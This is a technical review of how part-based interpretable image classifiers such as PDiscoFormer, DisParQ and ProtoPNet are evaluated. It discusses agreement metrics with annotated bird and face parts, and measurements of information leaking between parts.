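Replacing a part can reveal some of what is missing. In a photograph of a Brewer's blackbird, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the wing with that of a red-winged blackbird, which has a red shoulder patch. IsoPartFormer then classified the bird as a red-winged blackbird. In 60 photographs that the model had classified correctly, swapping one part for the same part of the runner-up species changed the prediction to that species in 14% of cases. For the breast and belly, the figure was 60%. Removing a part changed the prediction in only 2% of cases, so the model usually didn't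 need any one part, but a wrong part could sometimes mislead it.

A swap still doesn't isolate the effect of colour, because the new wing may also differ in size, pose and lighting. You could test the colour by repainting only the shoulder patch. The result would be easy to interpret in a model that encodes each part separately. But in PDiscoFormer, the repainted patch could also change the head's features, and part of the effect would then show up in the head's score.

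### The same bird in other models

Part-prototype networks and concept bottleneck models explain the classification of the same bird differently. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a clay-colored sparrow in a photograph has a similarity score of 3.954 to a prototypical head of its own species and 1.447 to that of a Brewer's sparrow. At the start of training, their part-prototype network, ProtoPNet, gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With those weights, the two prototypes together would add 3.23 to the clay-colored sparrow's score and subtract 0.53 from the Brewer's sparrow's score.

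Chen and colleagues argue that models based on part attention show which parts they use but, unlike ProtoPNet, do not show which training photographs those parts resemble. This criticism also applies to PDiscoNet. IsoPartFormer partly addresses it by showing each part next to the same part in training images of the predicted class.

A similarity score doesn't show in what respect two birds' heads are alike. It is computed from the distance between two feature vectors, and the same distance could reflect the stripes on the crown or the shape of the bill. Rudin's caption for another clay-colored sparrow says that one prototype "seems to consider the abdomen and leg". Rudin helped design the network, so if she has to guess what a prototype responds to, other users will too. ProtoPNet also keeps only the best-matching patch for each prototype, so its explanation, unlike a part partition, doesn't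 account for the whole bird.

A concept bottleneck model would describe the sparrow in words, with attributes such as a brown crown or a cone-shaped bill. This supplies the "what" that the other two leave out, but not the "where", and the list is limited to attributes its designers included. If clay-colored and Brewer's sparrows had the same answers for all 112 attributes, the list would give no reason for choosing between them. The words can also be misleading. Aniraj and colleagues point out that a prediction of "has a black bill" may depend heavily on features outside the bill.

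A map of the crown, the attribute "striped" and a matching crown from a training photograph would be more informative together than any of them alone. The combination would still depend on locality, because if the crown's features contain information about the breast, all three could point to the crown when the evidence came from the breast.

### What would count against each premise

You can check the first premise by arithmetic. Tomczyk and colleagues added up the terms of IsoPartFormer's scores for all 5,794 test photographs in CUB, and the sums differed from the model's output by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error. A larger difference would mean a programming mistake or another route from the image to the classifier. The other three premises are empirical. They can hold for one trained model but not for another with the same architecture, or for faces but not for birds.

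Locality is false if changing the pixels of the wings, while keeping the head map fixed, substantially changes the head vector. Another sign that locality fails is that the head vector predicts wing colour better than the head's pixels allow. The comparison with the head's pixels is needed because many birds have matching heads and wings, so even a perfectly local head vector would predict wing colour to some extent. Aniraj and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found leakage in every backbone they tested.

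The claim that parts are semantically consistent would be false if one part index often covered heads in some photographs and tails in others. A few good examples can't rule this out. Pardyl and colleagues show a DisParQ concept marking the same part of a bird in five photographs, but a concept that failed in a fifth of all photographs would still look right in five randomly chosen ones about a third of the time. Measuring consistency requires annotations or human judgements across a whole test set.

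The last premise is about people, so measurements of the maps can't show whether it is true. Huang and Li use the error in locating annotated points as "a proxy of interpretability", but a map can be centred on the right point and still mean nothing to the person looking at it. Evidence against the premise would include people giving the same part different names, or predicting the model's answers no better with the maps than without them. In a pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues, people who saw PDiscoFormer's explanations did about as well as chance at picking the correct species from four candidates.

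## Whether the parts agree with parts that people have annotated

Researchers test the third premise of the argument, that a part index means the same thing in every image (semantic consistency), by comparing part maps with points or masks that people have drawn on the test images. Most of their scores also measure whether the same kind of thing always gets the same index. A model could use part 1 for the heads of blackbirds and part 2 for the heads of gulls. Each index would have a fixed meaning, but a user would have to learn two colours for heads.

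### Predicting the annotated points

Keypoint regression error measures how accurately a linear regression predicts the annotated points from the centres of the part maps. It is the average distance between the predicted and annotated points, as a percentage of a reference length. For CUB, the PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer papers use the size of the bird's bounding box as the reference length.

A low error doesn't require a part at each point. Suppose one part always covers the tail and another always covers the breast. Suppose also that the line from the tail part's centre to the breast part's centre, extended by half its length, always ends at the beak. The regression can then place the beak exactly, at 1.5 times the breast's position minus 0.5 times the tail's, although no part covers it.

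Something similar seems to happen with faces. Van der Klis and colleagues compared PDiscoNet with a method that clusters the features of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The clustering method tends to put the whole face into one part. With eight parts, it had a landmark error of 10.7%, slightly lower than PDiscoNet's 11.1% with four parts, apparently because the centres of the face, hair and clothing are enough to estimate where the eyes are. But the clustering method's normalised mutual information, the agreement score quoted in earlier sections, was only 1.1 out of 100, against 76.0 for PDiscoNet.

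The two measures also give conflicting results for the trained models. With 16 parts, Huang and Li's model locates facial landmarks with less error than PDiscoNet (7.6% against 9.5%), but its agreement score is lower (62.2 against 77.4). When Pardyl and colleagues fine-tuned PIP-Net's backbone, its keypoint error on CUB improved from 9.9 to 9.1, although its parts got worse. They explain that the error falls when parts lie on the bird, even if each part covers a mixture of things.

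### Comparing two groupings of the same points

The other common measures don't use distances. Each annotated point has two labels, one from the annotators and one for the part the model assigns to that location, and the score compares how the two sets of labels group the points.

Suppose annotators marked 50 heads and 50 wings. A model puts 25 of the heads in part 1, the other 25 in part 2 and all the wings in part 3. Purity is the share of marked points that are of the most common kind in their part. No part contains both heads and wings, so the purity is 1.

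Normalised mutual information, or NMI, is

NMI = 2 I(Y; C) / (H(Y) + H(C))

Y is the annotated label of a point and C is its part. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and I is how much knowing the part reduces the uncertainty about the annotated label. The two annotated labels, head and wing, are equally common, so H(Y) = 1 bit. The parts hold a quarter, a quarter and a half of the points, so H(C) = ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. The part determines whether a point is a head or a wing, so I is 1 bit, and the NMI is (2 × 1)/(1 + 1.5) = 0.80.

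The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, counts pairs of points. The 100 points form 4,950 pairs. The two groupings disagree only about the 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of heads that the model separates, so they agree on 87.4% of pairs. This share is the Rand index, RI. A random assignment with the same part sizes would agree on 50.1% on average, and the ARI removes this chance agreement:

ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI]) = (0.874 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.75

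If part 1 is the crown and part 2 is the beak, the model has divided the head sensibly, but the finer division lowers its NMI by a fifth and its ARI by a quarter. The scores would be the same if part 1 held the heads of blackbirds and part 2 the heads of gulls, because all of these points are annotated as "head".

Other ways of grouping the same 100 points show where the measures differ:

| What the model does | Purity | NMI | ARI |
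|---|---|---|---|
| One part for heads, one for wings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heads split evenly between two parts | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Two parts, but five heads end up in the wing part | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| A separate part for every point | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Two parts that swap meanings in half the images | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The model that splits the heads has a higher NMI but a lower ARI than the model that makes five mistakes. Purity is perfect even when every point has its own part, so a purity score is hard to interpret without knowing how many parts the model uses.

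In the last row, the model separates the head from the wing correctly in every photograph. Its scores drop sharply because the calculation pools the points from all the images. Van der Klis and colleagues pool them so that a model can get a perfect score only if each part matches the same annotated part throughout the dataset. A score computed within each image and then averaged would not be affected by the swap.

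On CUB, all these scores depend only on the few points that annotators marked, so a head map that spreads into the surrounding sky gets the same score as one that stops at the edge of the head.

Part-prototype networks have their own measures, which Schlinge and colleagues credit to Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023), a different group from Huang and Li. The consistency score is based on whether a prototype falls on the same annotated part in different images, and the stability score on whether it stays there when the image is slightly disturbed. A prototype that always falls on the wrong part can be perfectly stable. Each ProtoPNet prototype also belongs to one species, so even a high consistency score wouldn't show that the network divides a blackbird and a gull into the same parts.

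### The main comparison

In their PDiscoFormer paper, Aniraj and colleagues compile the published scores. The figures below are for 16 parts on CUB and 50 on PartImageNet, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | CUB NMI | CUB ARI | PartImageNet NMI | PartImageNet ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered DINO features | 50.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 16.5 |
| Huang and Li | 43.9 | 21.1 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| PDiscoNet | 56.9 | 38.1 | 41.5 | 14.2 |
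| PDiscoNet with DINOv2 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 29.5 | 27.8 |
| PDiscoFormer | 73.4 | 55.8 | 46.3 | 62.2 |

PDiscoFormer's parts agree best with the annotated parts on both datasets, whether measured by NMI or ARI. On birds, changing PDiscoNet's backbone to DINOv2 adds 12 points of NMI and 5 of ARI, while PDiscoFormer's other changes add 5 points of NMI and 12 of ARI. The conclusion that birds' parts come mainly from pretraining therefore depends partly on using NMI.

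Every model has a lower NMI on PartImageNet than on birds. ARI is also lower for all of them except PDiscoFormer, which scores 62.2 on PartImageNet and 55.8 on birds. The two measures can move in opposite directions because ARI counts pairs of points, so common parts dominate it. A kind of part with ten times as many points forms about a hundred times as many pairs. PDiscoFormer may handle the common kinds of part well and the rare ones badly, which would hurt its NMI more than its ARI. When PDiscoNet uses DINOv2, its NMI on PartImageNet falls by 12 points and its ARI nearly doubles, so whether DINOv2 helps depends on the measure.

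### Why mixed categories are harder

PartImageNet divides its objects into 11 groups and gives each group between two and five annotated parts, about 40 in total. A model with 50 parts has enough to match each of these separately, but a model with eight has to use each of its parts for several annotated ones. If the 40 annotated parts were equally common and an eight-part model sorted them perfectly, five to each of its own parts, its NMI would be only 0.72. PDiscoFormer with eight parts scores 0.29, so the shortage of parts explains only some of the gap between its score and a perfect 1.

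The rest probably has more to do with how rarely the images share parts. Van der Klis and colleagues note that clustering transformer features works when most parts appear in nearly every image, and that otherwise the parts tend to take on several meanings. Snakes have no wheels, for example, so the model can use the part that marks wheels on cars for something else in images of snakes. Learning is also harder because some photographs contain several objects, occasionally from different groups, while the class label describes only one.

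The annotation also makes high scores harder to reach because it labels the parts of each group separately, so a bird's head and a fish's head count as different kinds of part. Suppose there are 50 each of bird heads, fish heads, bird tails and fish tails. A model with one part for all heads and one for all tails gets an NMI of 0.67 and an ARI of 0.50, although most people would call its parts consistent. A model that only separates whole birds from whole fish, without finding any parts of either, gets the same scores.

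Pardyl and colleagues tested how well a model could do by recognising the group alone. In their retrieval test, they took an annotated region, described it by the concepts it contained, and ranked the regions of all other images by similarity. The top result was correct if it showed the same annotated part. DisParQ's top result was correct 79.7% of the time, and PDiscoFormer's, with 50 parts, 71.8%. A ranking based only on each region's group scored 43.9%, so both models recognise parts to some extent.

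The order of the methods changes when the whole ranking is scored. Mean average precision, which is high when all the regions with the right label come near the top, is 45.9 for PDiscoFormer, 44.7 for the ranking by group and only 30.5 for DisParQ. This is probably because DisParQ spreads one annotated part over several of its 1,024 concepts. It can easily find one very similar head, but it ranks many other heads low because they fall under other concepts.

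### High accuracy with poor parts

For Oxford Flowers, Aniraj and colleagues measure foreground overlap, which is the area shared by the flower and the combined parts, divided by the area covered by either. PDiscoNet with a DINOv2 backbone and eight parts classified 97.4% of the flowers correctly, but its overlap was only 13.2%. If the flower and the combined parts each covered 100 patches, they would share only about 23 at that overlap. With four parts, the accuracy was 95.5% and the overlap was 2.0%.

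The classifier receives only the part vectors, so the evidence for these correct answers came mostly from patches outside the flower. Leaves and surroundings may help, and those patches' features may also contain information about the flower itself.

On birds, accuracy and agreement with annotated parts can move in opposite directions. When Aniraj and colleagues increased the number of parts in PDiscoNet with DINOv2 from 4 to 16, NMI rose from 52.6 to 68.6 and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. Removing PDiscoFormer's presence loss for the foreground parts raised its accuracy slightly but lowered its ARI from 55.8 to 34.3.

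The same happens on a newer version of PartImageNet with 2,405 test images. With 25 parts, PDiscoNet with DINOv2 is slightly more accurate than PDiscoFormer (88.9% against 88.2%), but its NMI is lower (25.9 against 43.2).

Even two training runs of the same design can have similar accuracy but very different part purity. Pardyl and colleagues evaluated the released PDiscoFormer model with 50 parts on PartImageNet and retrained it with the original code. A linear classifier on the part vectors reached 89.8% accuracy for the released model and 88.6% for the retrained one. Purity was 54.9% for the released model and 35.5% for the retrained one, a drop that a developer who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect.

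Pardyl and colleagues tested DisParQ with 20 combinations of bank size and concepts per image, and accuracy stayed between 88.1% and 90.2%. Enlarging the bank from 1,024 to 8,192 concepts raised purity from 81.5% to 85.5%, but it lowered the average overlap between each annotated part and its best single concept, measured across images, from 16.3% to 5.8%. The larger bank divided the parts into purer concepts, but no single concept represented the same part across the dataset.

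### DisParQ against PDiscoFormer

Pardyl and colleagues compare their label-free model, DisParQ, with the released 50-part PDiscoFormer model on PartImageNet and the 16-part one on CUB. Before computing NMI and ARI, they relabel each concept with the annotated part it most often covers, so that DisParQ isn't penalised for using several concepts for one part. In the example with 50 heads and 50 wings, relabelling would raise both scores to 1 for the model that splits the heads.

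| Measure | PartImageNet: DisParQ | PartImageNet: PDiscoFormer | CUB: DisParQ | CUB: PDiscoFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 81.5 | 54.9 | 47.5 | 53.6 |
| NMI after relabelling | 69.8 | 48.4 | 44.9 | 65.6 |
| ARI after relabelling | 62.3 | 37.9 | 29.6 | 46.0 |
| Overlap with matched parts, per image | 35.9 | 29.1 | – | – |
| ARI within each image | 26.3 | 28.8 | – | – |
| Overlap of best single concept, across images | 16.3 | 2.0 | – | – |
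| Keypoint error (lower is better) | – | – | 9.36 | 2.87 |

DisParQ does better than PDiscoFormer on every PartImageNet measure in the table except ARI within each image, even though PDiscoFormer's training had included the test images and their class labels. A model can therefore learn good parts for mixed categories without class labels.

Some of DisParQ's lead probably comes from its larger number of concepts. Relabelling can merge concepts that cover the same part, but it can't split a concept that covers several parts. PDiscoFormer's purity rises from 15.9% with 8 parts to 54.9% with 50, and DisParQ has 1,024 concepts.

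PDiscoFormer's 2.0% for the best single concept also looks worse than it is. Pardyl and colleagues average the overlap over all images that contain either the concept or the annotated part. If one part covered the heads of ten equally common groups of animals with 60% overlap, its score for bird heads would be 6%, because images of the other nine groups would count as zero. The measure lowers the score of any part that is shared across groups, and partition models are designed to share parts.

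On CUB, PDiscoFormer scores best on all four measures in the table. Pardyl and colleagues attribute its low keypoint error to its background map, which keeps the parts on the bird, and to its larger input images, which are 518 pixels a side instead of 224. DisParQ has to use some of its 16 concepts per image for the background.

DisParQ does score higher than PDiscoFormer on one CUB measure, a version of purity from the PIP-Net paper. For each concept, purity is how often a small window at the peak response contains the same body point, counted over only the ten images with the strongest response. DisParQ scores 54.5 and PDiscoFormer 40.4 with 16 parts, but PDiscoFormer scores 64.3 with four or eight parts.

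### The same model under two protocols

None of these figures can go into the table of published scores, because Pardyl and colleagues calculate keypoint error differently in the DisParQ paper. With 16 parts on CUB, PDiscoFormer has an error of 5.74% in its own paper and 2.87% in the DisParQ paper. Pardyl and colleagues divide distances by the size of the image instead of the bird's bounding box, which makes the percentages smaller. They also fit the regression differently and use both the centre and the mass of each part map as inputs.

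The NMI for the same number of parts is 73.4 in one paper and 65.6 in the other. Relabelling is supposed to remove a penalty, but it can also lower a score. If two parts both cover mostly crowns, but one also covers foreheads and the other napes, relabelling gives both the label "crown" and discards that difference. Pardyl and colleagues also resample the part maps to a coarser grid, so relabelling may account for only some of the drop.

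On PartImageNet, the PDiscoFormer paper uses 1,658 test images and the DisParQ paper uses 1,206. The earlier papers also reduce each annotated mask to its centre, whereas Pardyl and colleagues compare every grid cell inside the mask. The centre of a coiled snake can lie on the ground inside the coil, where a correct part map should show background. With 50 parts, PDiscoFormer's ARI is 62.2 in its own paper and 37.9 in the DisParQ paper, so comparing DisParQ's 62.3 with the published 62.2 would make the two models look equally good.

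### Fifteen points or seven regions

The level of detail in the annotation also affects which model scores best. In their 2026 paper on leakage, Aniraj and colleagues merge CUB's 15 points into seven regions: back, belly, breast, head, leg, tail and wing. The head region combines the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and eyes.

On these regions, PDiscoFormer has an NMI of 69.4 and an ARI of 47.8. Both are lower than the original scores with 16 parts, which were 73.4 and 55.8. NMI is about the same as the original score with eight parts (69.9), and ARI is higher (47.8 against 43.5). The number of parts affects the scores as much as the merging does, so these figures can't separate the two effects.

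A model's scores depend on how finely the annotations divide the object. Suppose all 15 points are visible in every photograph, and one model gives each point its own part. Scored against the 15 points, it gets 1.00 on both NMI and ARI. If the points are merged into seven regions, its NMI drops to 0.75 and its ARI to 0.32, although its maps haven't changed. A second model, whose seven parts match the merged regions exactly, gets 1.00 on both measures against the regions, but 0.75 and 0.32 against the 15 points. Which model is better depends on whether a beak counts as a part or as a piece of the head.

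Merging also gives the head more weight in the score. Seven of the 15 points are on the head, so if all points were visible, about 80% of the pairs that belong together would be pairs of head points, and the ARI would depend mainly on whether the model keeps the head in one part. Head pairs make up a smaller share in real photographs, because the far eye is often hidden.

Aniraj and colleagues chose the seven regions to match the groups of attributes that their new model learns to predict, such as bill shape and wing colour. They acknowledge that this evaluation favours parts that coincide with those regions. For faces, they merge the two eyes into one region, which penalises models such as PDiscoNet that give each eye its own part.

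### What people chose to annotate

All these scores treat the annotations as correct, but the annotations reflect choices that researchers made about a few kinds of object. CUB has seven points on the head and only one on each wing, so dividing the wing into several regions, as PDiscoFormer with 16 parts does, has little effect on the score. CelebA's five points mark the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, so a part for hair or ears could be consistent or erratic without affecting the score.

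Researchers also tend to test their models on datasets that have annotations. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the PDiscoFormer paper and call for ways to evaluate parts on larger and more varied datasets. Stanford Cars and Stanford Dogs, two common datasets for fine-grained classification, have no part annotations. For chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues used outlines that radiologists had drawn on 902 images. The outlines mark signs of disease rather than parts of the body, so researchers can't use them to check whether one of the model's parts consistently marks, for example, the left lung.

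Even good annotations leave out regions that matter for classification. Birdwatchers tell some similar species apart by a pale ring around the eye or a bar across the wing, and CUB has no point for either. A part that marked the wing bar in every photograph could be very useful for explaining a prediction, but its agreement score would depend on whether the bar passed through the single point on the wing.

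## Whether a part's features describe only that part

Even when a map fits a bird's wing exactly, the features pooled from that region can describe the head. Agreement between the maps and annotated parts is therefore no evidence for the argument's second premise, that each part vector describes only the region its map marks.

A part vector is fully local if changing the pixels outside the part's region would never change the vector. Information from outside the region can leak into the vector, either from the background or from another part of the same object.

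### How attention spreads information

In a vision transformer, each self-attention layer adds to every patch a weighted mixture of all the patches in the image. Leaving out some details, the update is

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V zⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j, and V is a learned matrix. Suppose an image has one wing patch and one head patch, each described by two numbers, the first for black and the second for yellow. The black wing is (1, 0) and the yellow head is (0, 1). If the wing patch gives itself a weight of 0.9 and the head a weight of 0.1, and V leaves the features unchanged, the wing patch becomes (1.9, 0.1). If the head were black, the wing patch would become (2, 0).

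Even a perfect wing map now pools a vector whose second number depends on whether the head is yellow. That number is small, but a classifier can multiply it by a large weight. A standard vision transformer repeats the mixing in 12 layers, so information about the head's colour has many chances to reach the wing's features.

Van der Klis and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the large receptive fields of their convolutional PDiscoNet mix information from outside a part into that part's features, but they didn't measure this leakage.

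### Predicting attributes from the wrong part

Aniraj and colleagues measured leakage between parts in their 2026 paper on "metonymy", the figure of speech that refers to a thing by something closely associated with it. They used PDiscoFormer to divide birds and faces into parts, and turned its maps into binary masks. They then used a frozen backbone to extract each part's feature vector in two ways.

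With late masking, the backbone processes the whole photograph, and the part vector is the average of the patches under the mask. With early masking, the same masks apply inside every attention layer, so patches from different parts never exchange information. Each part also gets its own copy of the class token, which attends only to that part's patches.

For each part, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of every part from that part's feature vector alone. For example, they used the wing vector to predict wing colour, bill shape and leg colour. They used 248 attributes of seven bird regions in CUB and 32 attributes of eight facial regions in CelebA. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which is high when the photographs that show an attribute get the highest scores for it.

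Part specificity is the accuracy from the right part minus the accuracy from the others:

PS(g) = (1/|M|) Σ_{k∈M} A(k, g) − (1/|N|) Σ_{k∈N} A(k, g)

A(k, g) is the accuracy with which part k predicts the attributes of region g. M is the set of discovered parts that match the region, and N is the set of the other discovered parts. If the wing part predicts wing attributes with an accuracy of 0.40 and the other parts average 0.38, the specificity for wings is the difference, 0.02. The final score is the average specificity over the regions.

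The backbones include DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) and a masked autoencoder, which was trained to restore hidden patches. Four others (CLIPpy, DenseSSL, SelfPatch and Segment Anything) have training or design choices that should make their features more local. SelfPatch and Segment Anything have no class token, so Aniraj and colleagues tested them only with late masking.

| Backbone | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
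|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
| Segment Anything | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

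With late masking, the right part has almost no advantage. The backbones score between 0.017 and 0.047 on birds and between 0.018 and 0.094 on faces. Early masking raises the score of every backbone that allows the comparison, to between 0.040 and 0.070 on birds and between 0.241 and 0.272 on faces.

The average over the seven backbones with both scores roughly doubles on birds and rises about sevenfold on faces. Aniraj and colleagues slightly overstate these increases as about threefold and tenfold.

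### Birds whose heads really do predict their wings

The obvious objection is that a low specificity doesn't require any leakage, because a bird's head really does say a lot about its wings.

Early masking uses the same photographs, masks and attributes as late masking, so comparing the two shows whether the head vector predicts wing colour only because certain heads go with certain wings. If it did, cutting the vector off from the wing patches would make no difference, because the correlation would remain. Specificity rises instead, so the late-masked vectors must contain information that the isolated parts don't.

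The objection still partly holds for birds. Even with early masking, specificity on CUB is at most 0.070, far below the scores on CelebA. Aniraj and colleagues attribute this to stronger correlations between the attributes of birds. The colour of a bird's head is a better predictor of how its wings look than wearing a hat is of smiling. The 0.019 for DINOv3 should therefore be compared with 0.070 rather than with an ideal score near 1.

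Aniraj and colleagues plot how accurately each discovered part predicts a region's attributes. With late masking, all parts predict them about equally well. Early masking creates a gap between the parts that match the region and those that don't, mainly because the non-matching parts get worse. This is what you would expect if those parts had been relying on leaked information. If the matching parts had improved instead, the explanation might be that isolated features are better predictors.

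The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the late-masked vectors are averages of patches while the early-masked ones apparently come from the class token. The backbones also weren't pretrained on isolated parts and may process them badly. I doubt this explains the result, since generally worse features should also worsen results for the right parts and shrink the gap.

Early masking may also leak some information. The outline of a head mask can reveal the bird's pose, and a patch on the border between two parts contains pixels from both. The early-masked scores serve as the leak-free baseline, so the table could somewhat understate the effect of leakage.

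### Chest X-rays

Part specificity requires each attribute to belong to a fixed part, which doesn't work for many medical findings because a lesion, for example, can be anywhere in either lung. For chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues instead used outlines radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. For each finding in an X-ray, they took the part whose linear classifier gave it the highest score and checked whether that part's mask overlapped the radiologist's outline.

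With RAD-DINO, a backbone pretrained on chest X-rays, the most predictive part overlapped the outline in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. With DINOv3, the rates were 49% and 57%.

This evidence is weaker than the results on birds and faces. More than half of RAD-DINO's improvement comes from one finding, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), where the rate rose from 40% to 90%. All the reported rates for pneumothorax are multiples of 10%, so they may come from only about ten X-rays. The average for the other findings rises from 54% to 59%.

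Factors other than leakage also affect the overlap test. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drainage tube, and a classifier can learn to recognise the tube instead of the lung. The most predictive part could then cover only the tube and count as a miss, even if its features were perfectly local. But the test is lenient, since a single shared pixel is enough for a hit.

### Whether a trained classifier uses what leaks

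Even if a linear classifier can extract wing colour from a head vector, PDiscoFormer may not use that information to name the species. To test this directly, Tomczyk and colleagues took trained classifiers and encoded each part separately, with all the other patches removed from the computation. The classifier then combined the part vectors as usual. In a second test, they also retrained the classifier and the last four layers of the backbone on isolated parts.

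| Dataset | PDiscoFormer as published | Parts isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Oxford Flowers | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| PartImageNet | 90.0% | 55.0% | 74.9% |
| Stanford Dogs | 85.7% | 28.6% | 75.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 85.6% | 30.8% | 88.1% |

PDiscoFormer's accuracy on birds falls by 33 points when its parts can't exchange information. Its accuracy on flowers hardly falls, perhaps because the colour and texture of a petal are often enough to identify the flower.

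Several controls suggest that the procedure itself didn't cause the drop in accuracy. When Tomczyk and colleagues encoded the whole bird photograph as one region, accuracy was 87.7%. Encoding all the foreground parts together, without the background, gave 85.5%. Accuracy fell further as they divided the bird into more regions, to 82.4% with two, 78.0% with three, 67.4% with five and 56.4% with PDiscoFormer's own parts (about eight per image). Leaving out the background therefore lowered accuracy by about two points, and separating the parts lowered it by another 29.

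Those 29 points don't measure how much of the decision depends on leakage, because isolated parts also look unlike anything the model was trained on, as Tomczyk and colleagues point out. Retraining removes much of that problem and brings accuracy on birds back to 85.1%, so the isolated parts contain most of the information needed to name the species. The published model didn't learn to extract that information. The recovery is somewhat inflated, however, because retraining updates the last four layers, which PDiscoFormer normally keeps frozen. On cars, the additional training makes the isolated model more accurate than the original.

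Tomczyk and colleagues also tested the classifiers by changing pixels in 200 bird photographs. They first replaced everything except one part with the average colour and measured how much that part's evidence for the class changed. For PDiscoFormer, the changes added up to 42.8% of the original evidence. They then replaced only the part, and its map still received evidence amounting to 66.0% of the original.

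The percentages depend on what replaces the pixels. A heavy blur lowers the first figure to 21.0% and raises the second to 108.4%. A blurred wing still shows its colour, so blurring is a poor test of what remains when a part disappears. Random noise gives 42.6% and 62.5%, close to the results with the average colour.

Leakage this large makes the part scores poor predictors of what would happen if a part were missing. Tomczyk and colleagues ranked PDiscoFormer's parts twice, first by their reported contributions and then by the actual effect of removing them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.34, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

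### Changing pixels outside a prototype's box

Researchers had already measured the same weakness in part-prototype networks. ProtoPNet draws a box around the region that most resembles a prototype, and a user will naturally assume that the similarity score depends only on what is inside the box. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023; presented at AAAI 2024) tested that assumption.

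For each test photograph in CUB, they found the prototype with the strongest response and the box that the network would show for it. They then searched for changes to the pixels outside the box that would weaken the response as much as possible, taking 40 small steps, each guided by the network's gradient. If the response depended only on the pixels inside the box, changing those outside it would have no effect.

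| Network | Fall in the prototype's response | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The shift is the average share of the area covered by the old and new boxes that lies in only one of them. These networks all used ResNet-34, a convolutional backbone. With VGG16, an older network with a smaller receptive field, ProtoPNet's response fell by only 7.0%, as you would expect if the receptive field causes the fall.

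Training can reduce the effect. Sacha and colleagues passed each photograph through ProtoPNet twice, once whole and once with everything outside the prototype's region hidden, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. They also hid random rectangles in the training photographs. With both changes, the response fell by only 1.7%, and accuracy before the attack stayed at 76.5%. With the hidden rectangles alone, the response fell by 5.0% and accuracy rose to 78.6%, which suggests that much of the sensitivity was unnecessary for accurate classification.

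The benchmark measures a worst case because it searches for harmful changes. It shows that pixels outside the box can change the score, but not how much they contribute in an ordinary photograph. Tomczyk and colleagues' test doesn't search for such changes, so it is more informative about that contribution. In their transformer-based version of ProtoPNet, replacing everything outside a region with the average colour changed 49.0% of the evidence. Encoding the regions separately lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 42.6%.

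The accuracy of ProtoViT, a part-prototype network designed for transformers, fell from 82.5% to 0.7% in the same test. Its regions cover only 16% of the image on average, so isolating them removes much of the bird as well as the leakage. But when Tomczyk and colleagues retrained it with larger parts, accuracy still reached only 44.8%.

### Predicting tail colour without the tail

For concept bottleneck models, locality means that the model predicts an attribute from the region the attribute describes. "Concept leakage" in this literature usually means that the attribute scores carry extra information about the class. Leakage and a lack of locality are separate problems, and a model could have either one without the other.

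Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out one body part at a time in the CUB photographs. Hiding the part that an attribute describes changed the attribute's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, only slightly more than the 0.107 change from hiding an unrelated part. In one example, the model predicted the same tail colour after the tail was hidden.

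The way researchers prepare the bird data makes this almost inevitable. In Koh and colleagues' version, all birds of a species have the same attributes, so a network that recognises the species from the head can fill in the correct tail colour. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes whose attributes are objects such as bowls and spoons, which are less tightly linked than the parts of a bird. The difference on COCO was larger, 0.144 against 0.095.

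Raman and colleagues also built a dataset without such links. Each picture contains triangles and squares in fixed positions, and the shape in one position gives no information about the others. They searched for the most damaging changes outside a given position, much as Sacha and colleagues did for prototypes. For a seven-layer network with perfect accuracy, these changes could shift a prediction by 1.0, the largest shift possible.

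Yet the same network did well in a simpler test that blacked out shapes. Hiding the relevant shape changed the prediction by 0.500, and hiding another shape changed it by only 0.052. A network can be completely vulnerable to changes elsewhere in the picture while normally relying on the right region. This is a good reason not to treat the results of a worst-case search as a measure of how much leakage normally occurs.

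Newer concept bottleneck models still have this problem on birds. The predictions of concept embedding models, which represent each attribute with a vector instead of a single number, changed by 0.035 when the relevant part was hidden and by 0.034 when an unrelated part was. For a probabilistic version, the changes were 0.008 and 0.007. These changes are smaller than the original model's, but that is hardly an improvement, since the predictions barely change even when the part they are supposed to describe is hidden.

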